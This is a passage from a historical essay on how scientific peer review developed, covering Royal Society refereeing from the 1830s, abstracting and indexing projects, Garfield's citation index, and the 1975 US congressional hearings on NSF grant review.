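Almost 300 referee reports survive from 1830 to 1848, on about 230 papers. Just over half of the reports that make a clear recommendation favour publication, yet the *Transactions* printed 386 papers between 1832 and 1848. Some reports have probably been lost, but the gap is so large that the Society was very likely still printing papers that no referee had seen, despite the Duke's announcement. Fifteen men wrote half of the reports, and Airy alone wrote 27.

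Referees wanted a paper to contain something new, and they complained at length about bad prose. They could check a proof but rarely tested an experiment. Unlike the old Paris academicians, London referees judged only what was on the page. Faraday said of one paper in 1831 that he would have to make experiments before he felt satisfied, but added, "This I have not time to do nor should it be expected."

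Some referees put in far more effort than others. In 1877 Robert Clifton apologised for writing a 24-page report on two optics papers. In 1953 the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin wrote barely 50 words on Francis Crick and James Watson's full account of the structure of DNA, according to Marginal Revolution's *The early history of peer review* (2024). Apart from yes and no answers, she asked only that they touch up their photographs to remove the reflections of chairs. Her report is one of 1,600 from 1949 to 1954 that the Society has since made public, according to Horizons' *Publishing rubbish*.

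Authors sometimes learned what referees had said about their papers. George Gabriel Stokes, the physicist who was a secretary of the Society from 1854 to 1885, often paraphrased useful comments in letters to authors. When he had refereed a paper himself, he often sent the author his signed report, but authors did not routinely receive the other referees' reports. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, writes that an author would never know what the referees had said, but her own earlier article makes clear that this is too strong.

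Granville claimed in the 1870s that refereeing had raised the value of the *Transactions* "a hundred-fold" in the eyes of foreign scholars. He had campaigned for reform and offered no measurement to support the claim. Fyfe and her co-authors find that at least part of the improvement was in the writing, because referees cut rambling introductions and authors learned to expect these cuts.

The best-known failure came in 1845, when John James Waterston, an unknown author, sent in a paper on the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. It anticipated work by James Clerk Maxwell and others by ten or fifteen years, but a referee called it "nothing but nonsense" (quoted in Gibson, *Perils of Peer Review*). The manuscript stayed in the Society's archive until the physicist Lord Rayleigh, then a secretary of the Society, came across an old summary and had the paper printed in 1892. Rayleigh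 concluded that learned societies were a poor channel for speculative work by unknown authors, because a referee acting for a society "naturally hesitates to admit into its printed records matter of uncertain value".

### The *Proceedings*, the *Transactions* and the printer's bill

The first issue of the *Proceedings* came out in February 1831, a few months before Whewell's scheme began. It carried summaries of the papers read at the Society's meetings, and people outside the fellowship asked for copies within weeks. By 1833 the Society was printing 1,500 copies of each issue, compared with 1,000 of the *Transactions*.

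Because fellows could now read about meetings in the *Proceedings*, the *Transactions* could become more selective. The share of papers it printed fell from about three-quarters under Joseph Banks to a little over 40% between 1835 and 1846, and to around 30% by the late 1850s. Referees helped to decide which papers to print, but about half of all papers never went to a referee, and the secretaries and the Committee decided on those. Rejection was milder than it is today, since a summary of the paper usually appeared in the *Proceedings* anyway.

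Cost was a large part of why the Society chose papers carefully. *Transactions* papers were long and full of engravings. Publishing took 45% of the Society's ordinary spending between 1828 and 1833, and over the next decade the *Transactions* sold only 130 to 160 copies a year. Most copies went free to fellows. Publishing in the *Transactions* also carried prestige. From 1840, fellows who had published there paid less for life membership, while a paper in the *Proceedings* earned no discount.

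By 1894 the costs were out of control, and the treasurer, John Evans, asked the Council for limits on length and illustrations and for closer scrutiny of papers at an early stage. He also wanted referees to read every paper by an outsider, including those meant for the *Proceedings*, but the Council refused. It set limits for the *Transactions* but left loopholes that authors used, and the Committee sometimes approved papers of more than a hundred pages despite a 40-page limit. The Society also began to ask referees whether an author could shorten a paper or use fewer illustrations "with a view to economy". From 1907 it gave them an estimate of the printing costs, but nobody explained how they should weigh cost against merit.

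In 1896 the Society set up Sectional Committees, one for each main branch of science. Their chairmen suggested referees and, together with a secretary, could approve short papers for the *Proceedings* without consulting a referee. Joseph Lister, the president, promised more secure and more rapid judgements. In 1902 the chemist Henry Armstrong, a member of the Council, objected that the machinery had become "complicated rather than simplified". He called the use of two referees for each *Transactions* paper an anachronism in most cases, and asked for an editor with power to decide.

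The delays support Armstrong. In the 1890s the Society took an average of 35 to 40 days to decide on a paper for the *Proceedings*, usually without referees, and 80 to 110 days for the *Transactions*. Referees had to read a paper one after another because the Society had only one manuscript of it. When the physicist Joseph Larmor submitted a paper on the ether, J. J. Thomson kept it throughout December 1893 and January 1894. The next referee, G. F. Fitzgerald, apologised three times before reporting in mid-April and admitted that he "had almost forgotten all about it". Larmor waited almost six months for acceptance.

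### Journals without referees

Elsewhere, many editors avoided these delays by doing without referees. In 1835 the French academy, once the model of thorough examination, founded a weekly, the *Comptes rendus*. It chose not to ask for reports before publication so that the journal could publish quickly.

Commercial journals such as the *Philosophical Magazine* and *Nature* had to come out on schedule. Their editors were usually looking for material and had little reason to wait for a professor to review it. In Germany, powerful editors ran the main physics journals. Max Planck sat for many years on the board of the *Annalen der Physik*, and few physicists would have doubted his ability to choose papers. Baldwin stresses that readers before the Second World War did not consider such journals less scientific than those with referees.

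Even American editors who used referees did so selectively. They often printed papers they liked without asking anyone, and sought an outside opinion when they wanted support for rejecting one. Referees' reports for the *Physical Review*, the journal of the American Physical Society, could be flippant. Howard Robertson, a frequent referee, suggested that one paper would be better "if it were written in invisible ink". The journal had no standard questionnaire for referees until 1935, and did not officially send every paper to a referee until the 1960s.

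Albert Einstein therefore had no reason to expect a referee. In 1935 the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, had printed his paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, a provocative attack on quantum theory, without outside reports. In the summer of 1936 Einstein and Rosen sent Tate a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Six weeks later Tate sent them a critical report and asked for a response. Einstein answered that he and Rosen had not authorized Tate "to show it to specialists before it is printed". He saw no need to reply to comments he considered mistaken, withdrew the paper, and never sent the journal another research article.

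Einstein and Rosen's conclusion was wrong, as the detection of gravitational waves in 2015 confirmed, so Tate had good reason to be cautious. Einstein objected to the procedure, and his complaint was fair by the customs he knew, since a named editor could take responsibility for a decision in a way that an anonymous specialist could not.

### From adviser to gatekeeper

Meanwhile, scientists had begun to expect more of referees. In the 1840s and 1850s, a referee advised a society on whether a paper would do the society credit. Towards the end of the century, people complained that there were too many papers and too many bad ones. The physiologist Michael Foster, a secretary of the Royal Society from 1881 to 1903, called the bad ones "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science". Baldwin connects such complaints with a new idea of the referee as a gatekeeper who protects the whole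 scientific literature.

The idea came well before the practice, even in Foster's own Society. While he was secretary, the Society printed most papers in the *Proceedings* without referees. In 1895 he complained privately that the *Proceedings* was taking work "not good enough" for the *Transactions*, but the next year his remedy was a 12-page limit. Practice changed between about 1900 and 1930, without any formal decision. The Society published 60% to 70% of its papers without a referee's report before the First World War, but only about 20% by 1930.

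Referees' opinions mattered more to authors from 1914, when the Society asked for "approved merit" in both journals and the *Proceedings* stopped carrying summaries of every submission. An author whose paper was rejected by the *Proceedings* had to go to another publisher.

Some scientists resented this. In 1922 an early British trade union for scientists described the Society's referees as "anonymous and irresponsible".

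### A century of referees' work

The Society's handwritten ledgers of its decisions are the best long-term record of how refereeing coped with growth. For *Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965* (2020), Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues transcribed the entries for every fifth year. These entries cover 6,665 manuscripts, 3,716 authors and 1,015 referees. The Society published 78.2% of the manuscripts in the *Proceedings* and 11.8% in the *Transactions*, and did not publish the remaining 10%. The data show who reported on each paper and what happened to it, but do not include the text of the reports.

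Submissions grew roughly fourfold between 1865 and 1935, or about 2% a year, and then levelled off. After 1890 nearly all the growth came from outsiders, whose submissions increased fivefold. Referees were almost always fellows, and the fellowship shrank from 650 in the 1860s to about 450 in the 1930s.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | about 100 (late 19th century) | about 400 (1930s) |
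| Fellows who refereed in a year | about 50 (1860s–70s) | about 140 (1930s) |
| Share of the fellowship who refereed | about 8% (1880s) | about 30% (1930s) |
| Average reports per referee | about 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| Reports by the busiest individuals | 8 or 9 (1870s–80s) | more than 16 (mid-20th century) |
| Share of reports by the busiest fifth | about 37% (late 19th century) | about 50% (mid-20th century) |

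Working backwards through the load formula from the study's averages gives the total number of reports:

- early period: 1.5 reports × 50 referees = 75 reports a year
- 1930s: 2.5 reports × 140 referees = 350 reports a year

By this reckoning, the number of reports grew 4.7-fold and the number of referees 2.8-fold, so the number of reports per referee rose by two-thirds. The rounded totals in the table give loads of 2.0 and 2.9, a rise of a little over 40%. If the Society had kept to 50 referees, each would have had to write seven reports a year in the 1930s. To hold the load at 1.5, it would have needed about 233 referees, more than half of all fellows.

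Much of this extra work came from the Society's choice to ask for more referee reports per paper. Submissions rose by half, from about 200 a year in the early 1910s to almost 300 by the late 1920s. Over roughly the same years, reports rose from about 100 a year to about 400, or from about 0.5 to 1.3 per paper. This increase in reports per paper added more to the work than the new submissions did.

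The average also does not show how unevenly the work was divided. Fyfe and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone writes the same number of reports and approaches 1 when one person in a large group writes them all. If four of five referees write one report each and the fifth writes three, the index is about 0.23. If the fifth writes six, it is 0.4. Among the Society's referees, the index rose from about 0.24 at the start of the twentieth century to almost 0.45. These values must cover only fellows who wrote at least one report, because most fellows wrote none in any given year and counting them would push the index above 0.7.

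The busiest fifth of referees wrote an average of 3.1 reports each in 1865 and 6.5 in 1965. They had university jobs, and other societies and publishers were also asking them for reports. In 1950 the chemist N. K. Adam begged the Society, "don't send me any more papers to referee for a long time". The ledgers for the 1950s begin to record fellows who declined. Little evidence survives to explain why the secretaries did not involve more people. Some fellows were too old or lived too far away, and others may have been unreliable.

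Submissions to the Society quadrupled, but the proportion it left unpublished stayed between 8.5% and 13.5% for the whole century. After the Second World War, that proportion was about half the average for physics and biology journals. The Society handled the growth by printing more papers, at considerable expense, and most of them went into the *Proceedings*.

### The communicator's duty

Fyfe and her colleagues attribute the low refusal rate mainly to vouching. Every paper still needed a fellow to communicate it, and fellows stopped most weak or unsuitable work before it reached the secretaries. By this time they vouched for the work as well as the author's identity. In 1896 the secretaries told fellows that a communicator had to be satisfied with the "scientific value" of a paper, which made the communicator something like a first referee.

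When the secretaries trusted a communicator, they could accept his word for a paper without sending it to a referee. In 1921 the physicist Ernest Rutherford communicated seven papers, and the Society published all of them in the *Proceedings*. It sent only one to a referee, a paper by the mathematician Ralph Fowler, Rutherford's new son-in-law. The other six came from people associated with Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, whose work he could be expected to know.

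Vouching also let some people publish whom the Society otherwise kept out. It had no women fellows until 1945, but women could publish if they knew a fellow who was willing to communicate their work. The geneticist William Bateson did this for several of his women colleagues, and by the 1920s women made up about 7% of authors.

The steady refusal rate has another possible explanation. As in Banks's day, a refusal reflected badly on the communicator, so the officers preferred to persuade the author to withdraw. In the nineteenth century a secretary often arranged this without consulting referees, much like a modern desk rejection. From the 1930s some fellows worried that few referees were brave enough to criticise a paper communicated by someone eminent. A low refusal rate could mean that communicators were careful or that referees were deferential, and the ledgers do not show which.

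Vouching weakened as outsiders came to dominate submissions. Non-fellows had written barely 40% of submissions in the 1860s. By 1930 they submitted about three papers for every one by a fellow, so a smaller fellowship had many more to vouch for. Many of these outsiders were the fellows' own doctoral students, whom their supervisors had an interest in seeing published. In 1936 one fellow blamed supervisors for the growing bulk of "routine research" and reminded them that communicating a paper was "a duty as well as a privilege". A referee wished that fellows would improve their students' weak papers before sending them in, or not send them at all. There had been attempts in 1908 and 1925 to make fellows sign a declaration that they had read and evaluated the papers they communicated.

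The Society stopped trusting communicators to check papers and came to rely on referees instead. By the 1960s it required at least one independent referee other than the communicator.

Fellows also had less reason to volunteer. In the 1860s they mostly refereed one another's papers, for the benefit of the Society they belonged to. By the 1930s they were judging the work of strangers, who were less clearly their peers. Reforms in 1968 let the editors look for referees outside the fellowship. In 1990 the Society stopped requiring a communicator, dissolved the Committee of Papers after 238 years and put a named editor in charge of each journal, as Armstrong had wanted in 1902. It wanted more referees to share the work and more papers from abroad.

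### Where the post-war papers went

World scientific output had been growing by 2% to 3% a year, but around the Second World War the rate rose to about 8%, enough to double output in nine years. But submissions to the Royal Society hardly grew between the end of the war and the 1960s. Authors were sending their papers to new specialised journals, many from commercial publishers such as Pergamon and Elsevier. These journals published faster and did not require a fellow's support.

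The Society's fellows kept the average load manageable while submissions grew by 2% a year, but they never faced growth of 8%, so their record can't prove that they would have managed at that rate. The Society also kept refereeing when it might have competed by publishing faster without it. In 1967 it considered a proposal to go back to printing some papers in the *Proceedings* without referees, which had been its practice for most of the journal's history, and dismissed it because of the risk of "a degeneration of standards". By then many of the new journals had begun to use referees too, and their editors had to find them without a fellowship to call on.

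## Abstracts, indexes and archives, 1830–1990

Before the Second World War, referees stopped few papers from being published, so readers had to search nearly everything that scientists submitted to find what they needed. Chemists, librarians and clerks wrote summaries, compiled indexes and stored copies, which helped readers find papers but did not show whether they were right.

### How fast the literature grew

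The historian Derek de Solla Price made the best-known estimate of this growth in the mid-twentieth century. According to Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, he studied the papers in *Philosophical Transactions* and the references in a 1961 index, and concluded that science doubles in size every 10 to 15 years.

Growth of this kind is exponential. The literature grows by the same percentage each year, so the yearly additions keep getting larger. If the yearly growth rate is g, then

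doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 5.08% a year, g is 0.0508 and the sum is 0.6931 ÷ 0.0496, or 14 years. Working backwards, Price's 10 to 15 years correspond to growth of between 7.2% and 4.7% a year.

Bornmann and Mutz estimated the growth of scientific publishing in two ways and got very different results. When they counted the papers in a large database, Web of Science, output grew by about 3% a year between 1980 and 2012, doubling about every 24 years. To reach further back, they took the 756 million references in those papers and counted how many pointed to each year since 1650. By this count, growth was less than 1% a year until the mid-eighteenth century, 2% to 3% until the period between the world wars, and 8% to 9% after that. They warned that the second method exaggerates growth, because scientists seldom cite very old papers, which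 makes early output look smaller than it was. They also suspected that the database covered only a small part of what scientists published. The true post-war rate was probably between 3% and 8%.

In a later paper also called *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases and found average growth of 4.10% a year since the seventeenth century, or a doubling every 17.3 years. The rate varied between periods. The doubling times below are calculated from their rates using the formula.

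| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.7 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| After 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

These rates describe the total number of papers published up to a given year. That total matters to someone searching the literature, whereas editors and referees handle the yearly additions. A literature that doubles every 14 years grows eightfold over a 42-year career. Price thought growth would eventually level off as people and money ran short, but Bornmann and colleagues found that unlimited growth fitted the record up to 2018 better.

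Fanelli and Larivière studied more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998. After allowing for co-authors, they found that individual scientists were not publishing more than their predecessors. Most of the growth in published papers therefore came from an increase in the number of scientists.

### Abstract journals

An abstract journal prints abstracts, or short summaries, of papers from many other periodicals, with a reference to each original, so that readers can decide which papers to look up. Williams and Bowden's *Chronology of Chemical Information Science* identifies the German *Pharmaceutisches Centralblatt* of 1830 as the first in chemistry. Its editors soon widened it to cover all of chemistry, and in 1856 it became the *Chemisches Zentralblatt*. The Chemical Society of London began printing abstracts in its own journal in 1871, and the American Chemical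 Society launched *Chemical Abstracts* in 1907. By then, chemists in three countries were summarising much of the same literature.

Counts of the German journal's abstracts differ. *Now searchable by structure* (2010), an announcement by FIZ CHEMIE, which digitised the journal, gives about 2 million abstracts on 900,000 pages over 140 years. A notice from the American Chemical Society's abstracting division, carried by Library Learning Space (2016), gives about 3 million. These totals imply an average of about 14,000 to 21,000 abstracts a year.

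By the 1950s *Chemical Abstracts* covered 5,000 periodicals (Garfield, *Citation Indexes for Science*, 1955). Chemists wrote many of its abstracts in their spare time, for little pay. Williams and Bowden describe "armies of workers" who compiled the period's indexes and reference works by making notes on slips of paper or cards, then coding and sorting them. Abstractors reported what a paper contained without repeating the experiment.

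### The *Catalogue of Scientific Papers*

Edward Bissell Hunt, an engineer with the US Coast Survey, collected references so eagerly in the 1850s that he was soon indexing whole runs of periodicals. He persuaded Joseph Henry, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, that scientists needed a catalogue of their papers. Henry did not want to pay for it and proposed it to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which passed it to the Royal Society in 1857.

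The historian Alex Csiszar (2017), in *How lives became lists and scientific papers became data*, describes how the Royal Society set out to list, by author, every scientific paper published in a periodical since 1800. Clerks copied the details of each paper onto slips, using carbon paper to make four at a time. By 1865, before printing began, the Society had spent £1,626, roughly what its two journals cost it in a year. The government paid for the printing. The first series, in six volumes, came out between 1867 and 1872 and listed 178,118 papers from 1,387 periodicals. The whole work ran to 19 volumes, the last published in 1925, and Paratext's *Catalogue of Scientific Papers, 1800-1900 (Royal Society)* counts 849,199 entries.

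Nobody had settled what counted as a scientific paper when the indexing began. The clerks had little training, so a committee chose the periodicals and the clerks indexed their contents. The committee excluded books, newspapers, encyclopaedias and the quarterly reviews. The astronomer John Herschel had written long encyclopaedia articles on light and sound, and asked unsuccessfully for them to be included. The committee also excluded the *Mechanics' Magazine*, though a few of its articles were indexed because a German journal had translated them. But the clerks did index journalists' summaries of talks, and sometimes listed an obituary under the name of the person who had died.

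Arranging everything by author also caused errors, because many papers were anonymous or signed only with initials. The cataloguers credited the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy with 17 papers signed "A.C." that Antoine Augustin Cournot had written. The arrangement was also little help to readers who knew a subject but no names. The Society planned a subject index in 17 volumes and completed four, according to Paratext's *Catalogue of Scientific Papers Subject Indexes*.

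Readers soon began using the *Catalogue* to compare how much scientists had published. It numbered each author's papers, and reviewers of the first volumes looked for the highest totals. When the chemist Justus von Liebig died in 1873, a eulogist mentioned his 317 titles. Candidates for the Royal Society had usually described their work in sentences, but by about 1876 nearly all submitted lists of publications instead. Csiszar argues that the *Catalogue* helped to make the paper the standard unit of scientific work, which people could count and compare. In 1867 the physiologist Michael Foster dismissed a colleague's short papers as "broken pieces of fact", but in 1903 he wrote that to publish new findings in large books, as Darwin had done, was "out of place and even dangerous".

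Csiszar does not claim that the *Catalogue* caused this change by itself. French candidates for academic posts had been printing accounts of their work for decades, and Charles Babbage had proposed counting papers in the *Transactions* as early as 1830. The counts were a poor measure of achievement. Cauchy came second in the first series with 481 entries, largely because he published his research in weekly instalments of a few pages. Of the 36 authors with at least 200 papers, 17 edited journals and published heavily in them.

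### Bound volumes and stored manuscripts

Libraries bound each year's issues into volumes and kept them. Every copy of a volume had the same page numbers, so a reference to a journal, volume and page worked in any library that owned it. Having many copies also protected papers against fire and neglect, as it had protected Lucretius's poem. The Royal Society helped by giving away copies of its journals. Fyfe and colleagues map the institutions that received free copies in 1765, and by 1878 the recipients were spread around the world. The Society later found this too expensive and cut the free list. Cardiff Central Library complained about cuts in 1921, and more followed in 1932.

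No single library held every scientific periodical. In 1864 the Royal Society's cataloguers had to visit the British Museum and the libraries of several other London societies to find periodicals that the Royal Society lacked. Later, the *World List of Scientific Periodicals* showed scientists which libraries held each title. By the 1950s it listed more than 50,000.

Learned societies also kept papers they had decided not to print. These manuscripts, including Waterston's paper on gases, were hard to find because the *Catalogue* covered only printed papers. Digital repositories would later make unpublished papers available to the public.

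### The conference of 1948

The Royal Society's Scientific Information Conference, held in London from 21 June to 2 July 1948, brought together libraries, publishers and abstracting services to discuss how to improve the whole system of scientific information. The physicist J. D. Bernal had made the boldest proposal, which was to distribute scientific papers from a central point. East (1998) recounts in *Professor Bernal's 'insidious and cavalier proposals'* that learned societies and national newspapers reacted with such hostility that Bernal's paper was withdrawn before the conference began.

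The delegates made many recommendations. D. J. Urquhart, a civil servant who worked on scientific information, believed in 1952 that they had achieved important results. But Line (1998), in *An information world apart*, found most of the recommendations still unfinished after fifty years, and thought that the plans to control the number of journals and make abstracting journals co-operate had never been realistic. Societies had their own journals to protect, and Bernal's experience had shown how firmly societies would defend them.

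### Instructions to authors

The delegates' modest recommendation that scientists learn how to prepare a manuscript suited editors better. In *Shaping Scientific Authorship in the Twentieth Century*, Fyfe (2026) studied the printed instructions that journals and societies gave to authors between the early 1900s and 1979. She suggests that the conference may have encouraged the spread of these instructions. She began with forty documents, mostly from British and American journals in science, engineering and medicine, and added two collections that staff at the US National Cancer Institute had made in the 1970s. She used what she could find, so her sample is not random.

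Editors wanted typescripts that the printer could set with as few changes as possible. They told authors how wide to make the margins, where to put tables, which symbols to use and how to write references. In 1950 the Royal Society explained how to draw a neat graph by tracing the curve onto stiff card with blue carbon paper and a hard pencil. If all authors followed such instructions, editors would not have to correct each paper by hand, and printers would make fewer mistakes.

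Journals had to persuade authors to follow their rules. In 1935 the *Journal of Experimental Biology* told authors in large bold type that they could avoid delay by doing so. The promise is plausible, but it shows what editors expected, not how much time was saved. Fyfe stresses that some of the saving came from shifting work to authors and their typists, who had to learn each journal's reference style. By the 1970s some American journals were charging authors for late changes and extra illustrations.

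The rules also gave editors a new reason to reject papers. In 1950 the Royal Society merely warned that readers might doubt the value of an obscurely written paper. By 1979 some journals were threatening to reject manuscripts for poor English or for not following the accepted style. Editors could check presentation much faster than substance, but a tidy typescript could still contain a false result. Some editors had also begun to ask about authors' conduct, and more than a dozen journals in the 1979 collection expected every named author to have approved the submission.

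### Garfield's citation index

Standard references also made it easier to build a citation index. A paper's references lead readers only to earlier work. Eugene Garfield, an American specialist in scientific information, wanted readers to be able to find everything that later cited the paper too. American lawyers had used such an index for court cases since 1873. Garfield mainly wanted to stop scientists from relying on fraudulent, incomplete or obsolete data because they had missed the criticism of it.

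He tested the idea on a paper of 1946 by Hans Selye about the "general adaptation syndrome", the theory that the body reacts in a similar way to many kinds of stress:

1. He took the journal that had published it and checked the reference list of every later article up to 1951, more than 500 in all.
2. He wrote down each article that cited Selye, and found 23.
3. He read the 23 to see what each author had used the paper for.

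The articles dealt with gout, leukaemia, pregnancy, asthma, spinal injuries and the salt in sweat. A standard medical index listed all of them, but none under "Adaptation", so a reader searching that subject would have missed them all. Some contained evidence that supported Selye's claims. Many mentioned him only in general terms, and several listed his paper without referring to it in the text.

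In a published index, clerks would do the first two steps once for all readers. A reader would look up Selye's paper by its code number and find the 23 articles listed beneath it, each marked as a review, an abstract or original research. Garfield estimated that an index to 100,000 medical papers a year, with ten references each, would need a million entries, which he thought feasible with punched cards. He launched his *Science Citation Index* in the 1960s.

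Readers still had to do the third step themselves. In law, a higher court can overrule a lower one, and the lawyers' index recorded later decisions that affected a case. Science has no such court, and Garfield's marks did not show whether a citing author agreed or disagreed with Selye. Garfield also suggested that the number of citations, which he called an "impact factor", would indicate a paper's influence better than the number of papers its author had written. By that measure, a paper that twenty people cited to refute it would score as high as one that twenty people confirmed.

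## How peer review became the mark of legitimate science, 1945–1990

In 1945 an editor could choose papers without consulting referees, and readers thought no worse of the journal for it. By the 1990s few journals in any country still worked that way. Historians offer two main explanations. One is that editors received more papers than they could read. The other is that American scientists, under attack in Congress over the public money they received, defended review by fellow experts as essential to science, and journals were then expected to use it too.

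### Editors with too many papers

For the first half of the twentieth century, the editorial board of the American weekly *Science* did all the journal's refereeing. In June 1955 the board members complained that reading and correcting hundreds of technical papers was "neither the best use of their time nor pleasant, satisfying work". Baldwin, who found the minutes, writes that they agreed to start sending papers to outside experts. When the *American Journal of Medicine* began in 1946, Alexander Gutman wanted to offer authors fast publication and made nearly all the decisions himself. But as the journal became popular he could not keep up, and by the 1960s he too was asking for outside opinions.

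Outside refereeing divided the same amount of reading among more people. Suppose 500 papers a year each need two readers. Ten board members would have to read 100 papers each. If the editor could call on 200 outside experts instead, each would read five.

Editors also needed copies of a manuscript to send to referees. *peer review and xerox machine* (2016), a blog post, quotes Ray Spier's estimate that a typist using carbon paper could make three to five copies at most. Typewriters also lacked many of the symbols that scientists used. From 1959, editors could buy or rent time on a Xerox photocopier and make as many copies as they liked. If three referees each keep a paper for a month, the author waits three months when they share one manuscript, but only one month when each has a copy.

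The photocopier made refereeing faster and cheaper for editors who already wanted it, but it can't have been the original reason refereeing spread. The board of *Science* made its decision four years before the machine went on sale, and the Royal Society had refereed papers for over a century by passing a single manuscript from one referee to the next.

In *The evolution of editorial peer review* (1990), the historian of medicine John Burnham argues that some editors adopted regular refereeing because of the number of submissions, while others wanted expert authority and objectivity as science became more specialised. He finds that the practice did not spread in an orderly way from one journal to the next.

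Editors wanted help because they were overworked, but they could also have hired assistants or rejected more papers themselves. Their workload also does not explain why scientists came to distrust journals that did not use referees.

### Federal money and its critics

Baldwin's explanation begins with US government spending on science, which by 1953 was 25 times its prewar level, according to her 2017 article. Her 2020 encyclopaedia entry gives the same multiple but measures the increase from 1948, which is less plausible because wartime research had already raised spending.

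Experts advised on who should get this money, but agency officials decided. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, small in-house panels called study sections read the proposals, and the directors of the institutes made the final decisions. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950 to support research in general, relied more on outsiders. Its staff mailed proposals to scientists for comment or brought panels of experts to Washington, then made the decisions themselves, treating the reviews as one consideration among several. Both agencies gave applicants a short summary of the reasons for a decision but did not show them the reviews.

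Politicians began to lose enthusiasm for research spending in the 1960s. In 1966 a Department of Defense study, Project Hindsight, concluded that the department's spending on basic research had done little to advance its goals, such as developing new weapons. By 1975 relations with the Soviet Union had eased, inflation and unemployment were high, and Congress was looking for savings.

William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, was one of three legislators who targeted the NSF. In March 1975 he began giving a monthly Golden Fleece Award for what he considered the worst use of taxpayers' money. The first two awards went to NSF projects. One was a study of why people are attracted to each other, and Proxmire told the agency to "get out of the love racket". The other was Ronald Hutchinson's research on why humans, rats and monkeys clench their jaws under stress. Hutchinson sued Proxmire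 for libel, and Proxmire eventually apologised in public.

John Conlan, a Republican congressman from Arizona, objected to two school courses funded by the NSF. Critics in his state accused one, a social science course called *Man: A Course of Study*, of teaching moral relativism. Conlan wanted to know how it had won funding, so he asked the NSF's director, Guyford Stever, for the complete reviews and the reviewers' names. Stever refused because the reviewers had written under an "implied promise of confidentiality". In May 1975 Conlan wrote again, reminding Stever of his own seat on the committee that oversaw the NSF.

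Robert Bauman, a Republican from Maryland, went furthest. He proposed an amendment that would have required the NSF to get Congress's approval for every grant, according to *Golden Fleece 2.0?* (2014). The House of Representatives included the amendment in its version of the bill authorising the agency's budget.

### The hearings of July 1975

While the bill was held up in House-Senate negotiations, a House subcommittee held six days of hearings on the NSF's reviewing. Physics Today's *Congressmen Conlan and Bauman attack NSF peer review* (1975) reported the opening exchanges. Conlan called the system "closed and unaccountable to the scientific community and to the Congress". He objected that nobody outside the agency could find out who had written a review or whether the reviewer had ties to the applicant. He had also reached several reviewers who did not know their reviews were supposed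 to be confidential, which weakened Stever's argument about an implied promise.

Stever replied that the system was working reasonably well, though nobody claimed it was perfect. In 1974 the agency had acted on 21,000 proposals with the help of 117,000 reviews, or between five and six per proposal. He thought much of the discontent came from a shortage of money. Rejected proposals had become much better, so respected scientists were seeing good work turned down and had begun to doubt that the competition was fair.

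The NSF had already made some concessions. In June its governing board had decided to let applicants see the full text of any review requested after 1 January 1976, and to publish a yearly list of reviewers' names without linking them to particular reviews. At the hearings, officials also promised an audit office to check that staff gave proper weight to both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

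Many witnesses defended the principle. One called expert review "an indispensable component" of deciding who gets funds, and another called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method'". Forty years earlier, Einstein had taken offence when an editor showed his paper to a specialist. Witnesses also described referees as selfless people working for the good of science. In a 2018 interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, Baldwin explains that this ideal left no room for rewarding referees. They also couldn't take credit for their work, because they had to stay anonymous to be candid.

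Conlan complained that the NSF's staff ignored expert referees, though he did not dispute that experts should judge proposals. The agency could therefore satisfy part of his criticism by giving referees more influence, which also suited scientists who wanted to keep Congress out of individual grants. The plans for congressional control of grants were dropped, but the two school courses lost nearly all their funding. Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 364* records that the House approved the final bill, which set new conditions on awards for school science courses, by 321 votes to 79 on 1 August.

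The hearings showed that scientists and officials had confidence in expert review, but they were a poor test of whether it worked, because many witnesses ran the system or depended on it for grants. Edmund Vandette, who studied the dispute for a doctorate, faced a similar problem when he interviewed people in government, universities and the NSF. In *The Issue of Peer Review* (1977), he found agreement that nobody had a better way to judge scientific competence, but also doubts that reviewers would support innovative research. His interviewees thought favouritism was possible but had not seen any.

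Congress or a president could reopen the question at any time. In a 2026 talk, Baldwin pointed out that since January 2025 the Trump administration has dismissed scientists from federal grant panels and ordered that political appointees control grantmaking.

### A new name for refereeing

The term "peer review" began to appear in the scientific press in the 1960s, usually referring to the NIH's grant panels or to doctors' assessments of other doctors. In 1973 the physician Irvine Page listed what it meant to different people. To American doctors it meant the organisations that checked their compliance with the Medicare laws, to the House of Lords it meant peers investigating other peers for moral turpitude, and to scientists it meant the panels that decided their grants. He did not mention journals. Over the rest of the decade, editors and scientists began to use the term for the refereeing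 of papers, and the publicity around the hearings helped to make it common.

Baldwin thinks the new name mattered because it limited who was qualified to judge. Unlike "referee", the word "peer" implied that a chemist's work should be judged by another chemist, not just by someone impartial. A 1976 House report likewise defined peers as people who know the applicant's specialised field, which would exclude almost any congressman.

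By 1989, American scientists increasingly regarded journals without systematic refereeing as unreliable. That year the editors of *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, objected that Americans were asking "far too much" of peer review, and insisted that their own reviewers only advised the editors, who made the decisions. They still used more and more referees, because they feared losing American authors and readers.

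### *Nature* before and after 1973

Editors at *Nature*, a commercial weekly in London, consulted referees when they chose to. Jack Brimble, who edited the journal until the mid-1960s, liked to hand out manuscripts to eminent scientists over lunch at his club. A recommendation from the right person could be enough to get a paper published. Reason, in *How Nature Became a 'Prestige' Journal*, writes that the physicist Lawrence Bragg, a Nobel laureate who knew the editors, sent a strong covering letter for Francis Crick and James Watson's first paper on the structure of DNA. The editors accepted it within three weeks without an outside referee. Bragg vouched for the authors much as a fellow of the Royal Society did when he communicated a paper.

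Authors without such backing could struggle to get published. In February 1963 Lawrence Morley, a geophysicist in Canada, sent *Nature* a paper that explained magnetic patterns in the ocean floor as a result of the floor gradually spreading. The journal rejected it, but in September published nearly the same hypothesis by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge.

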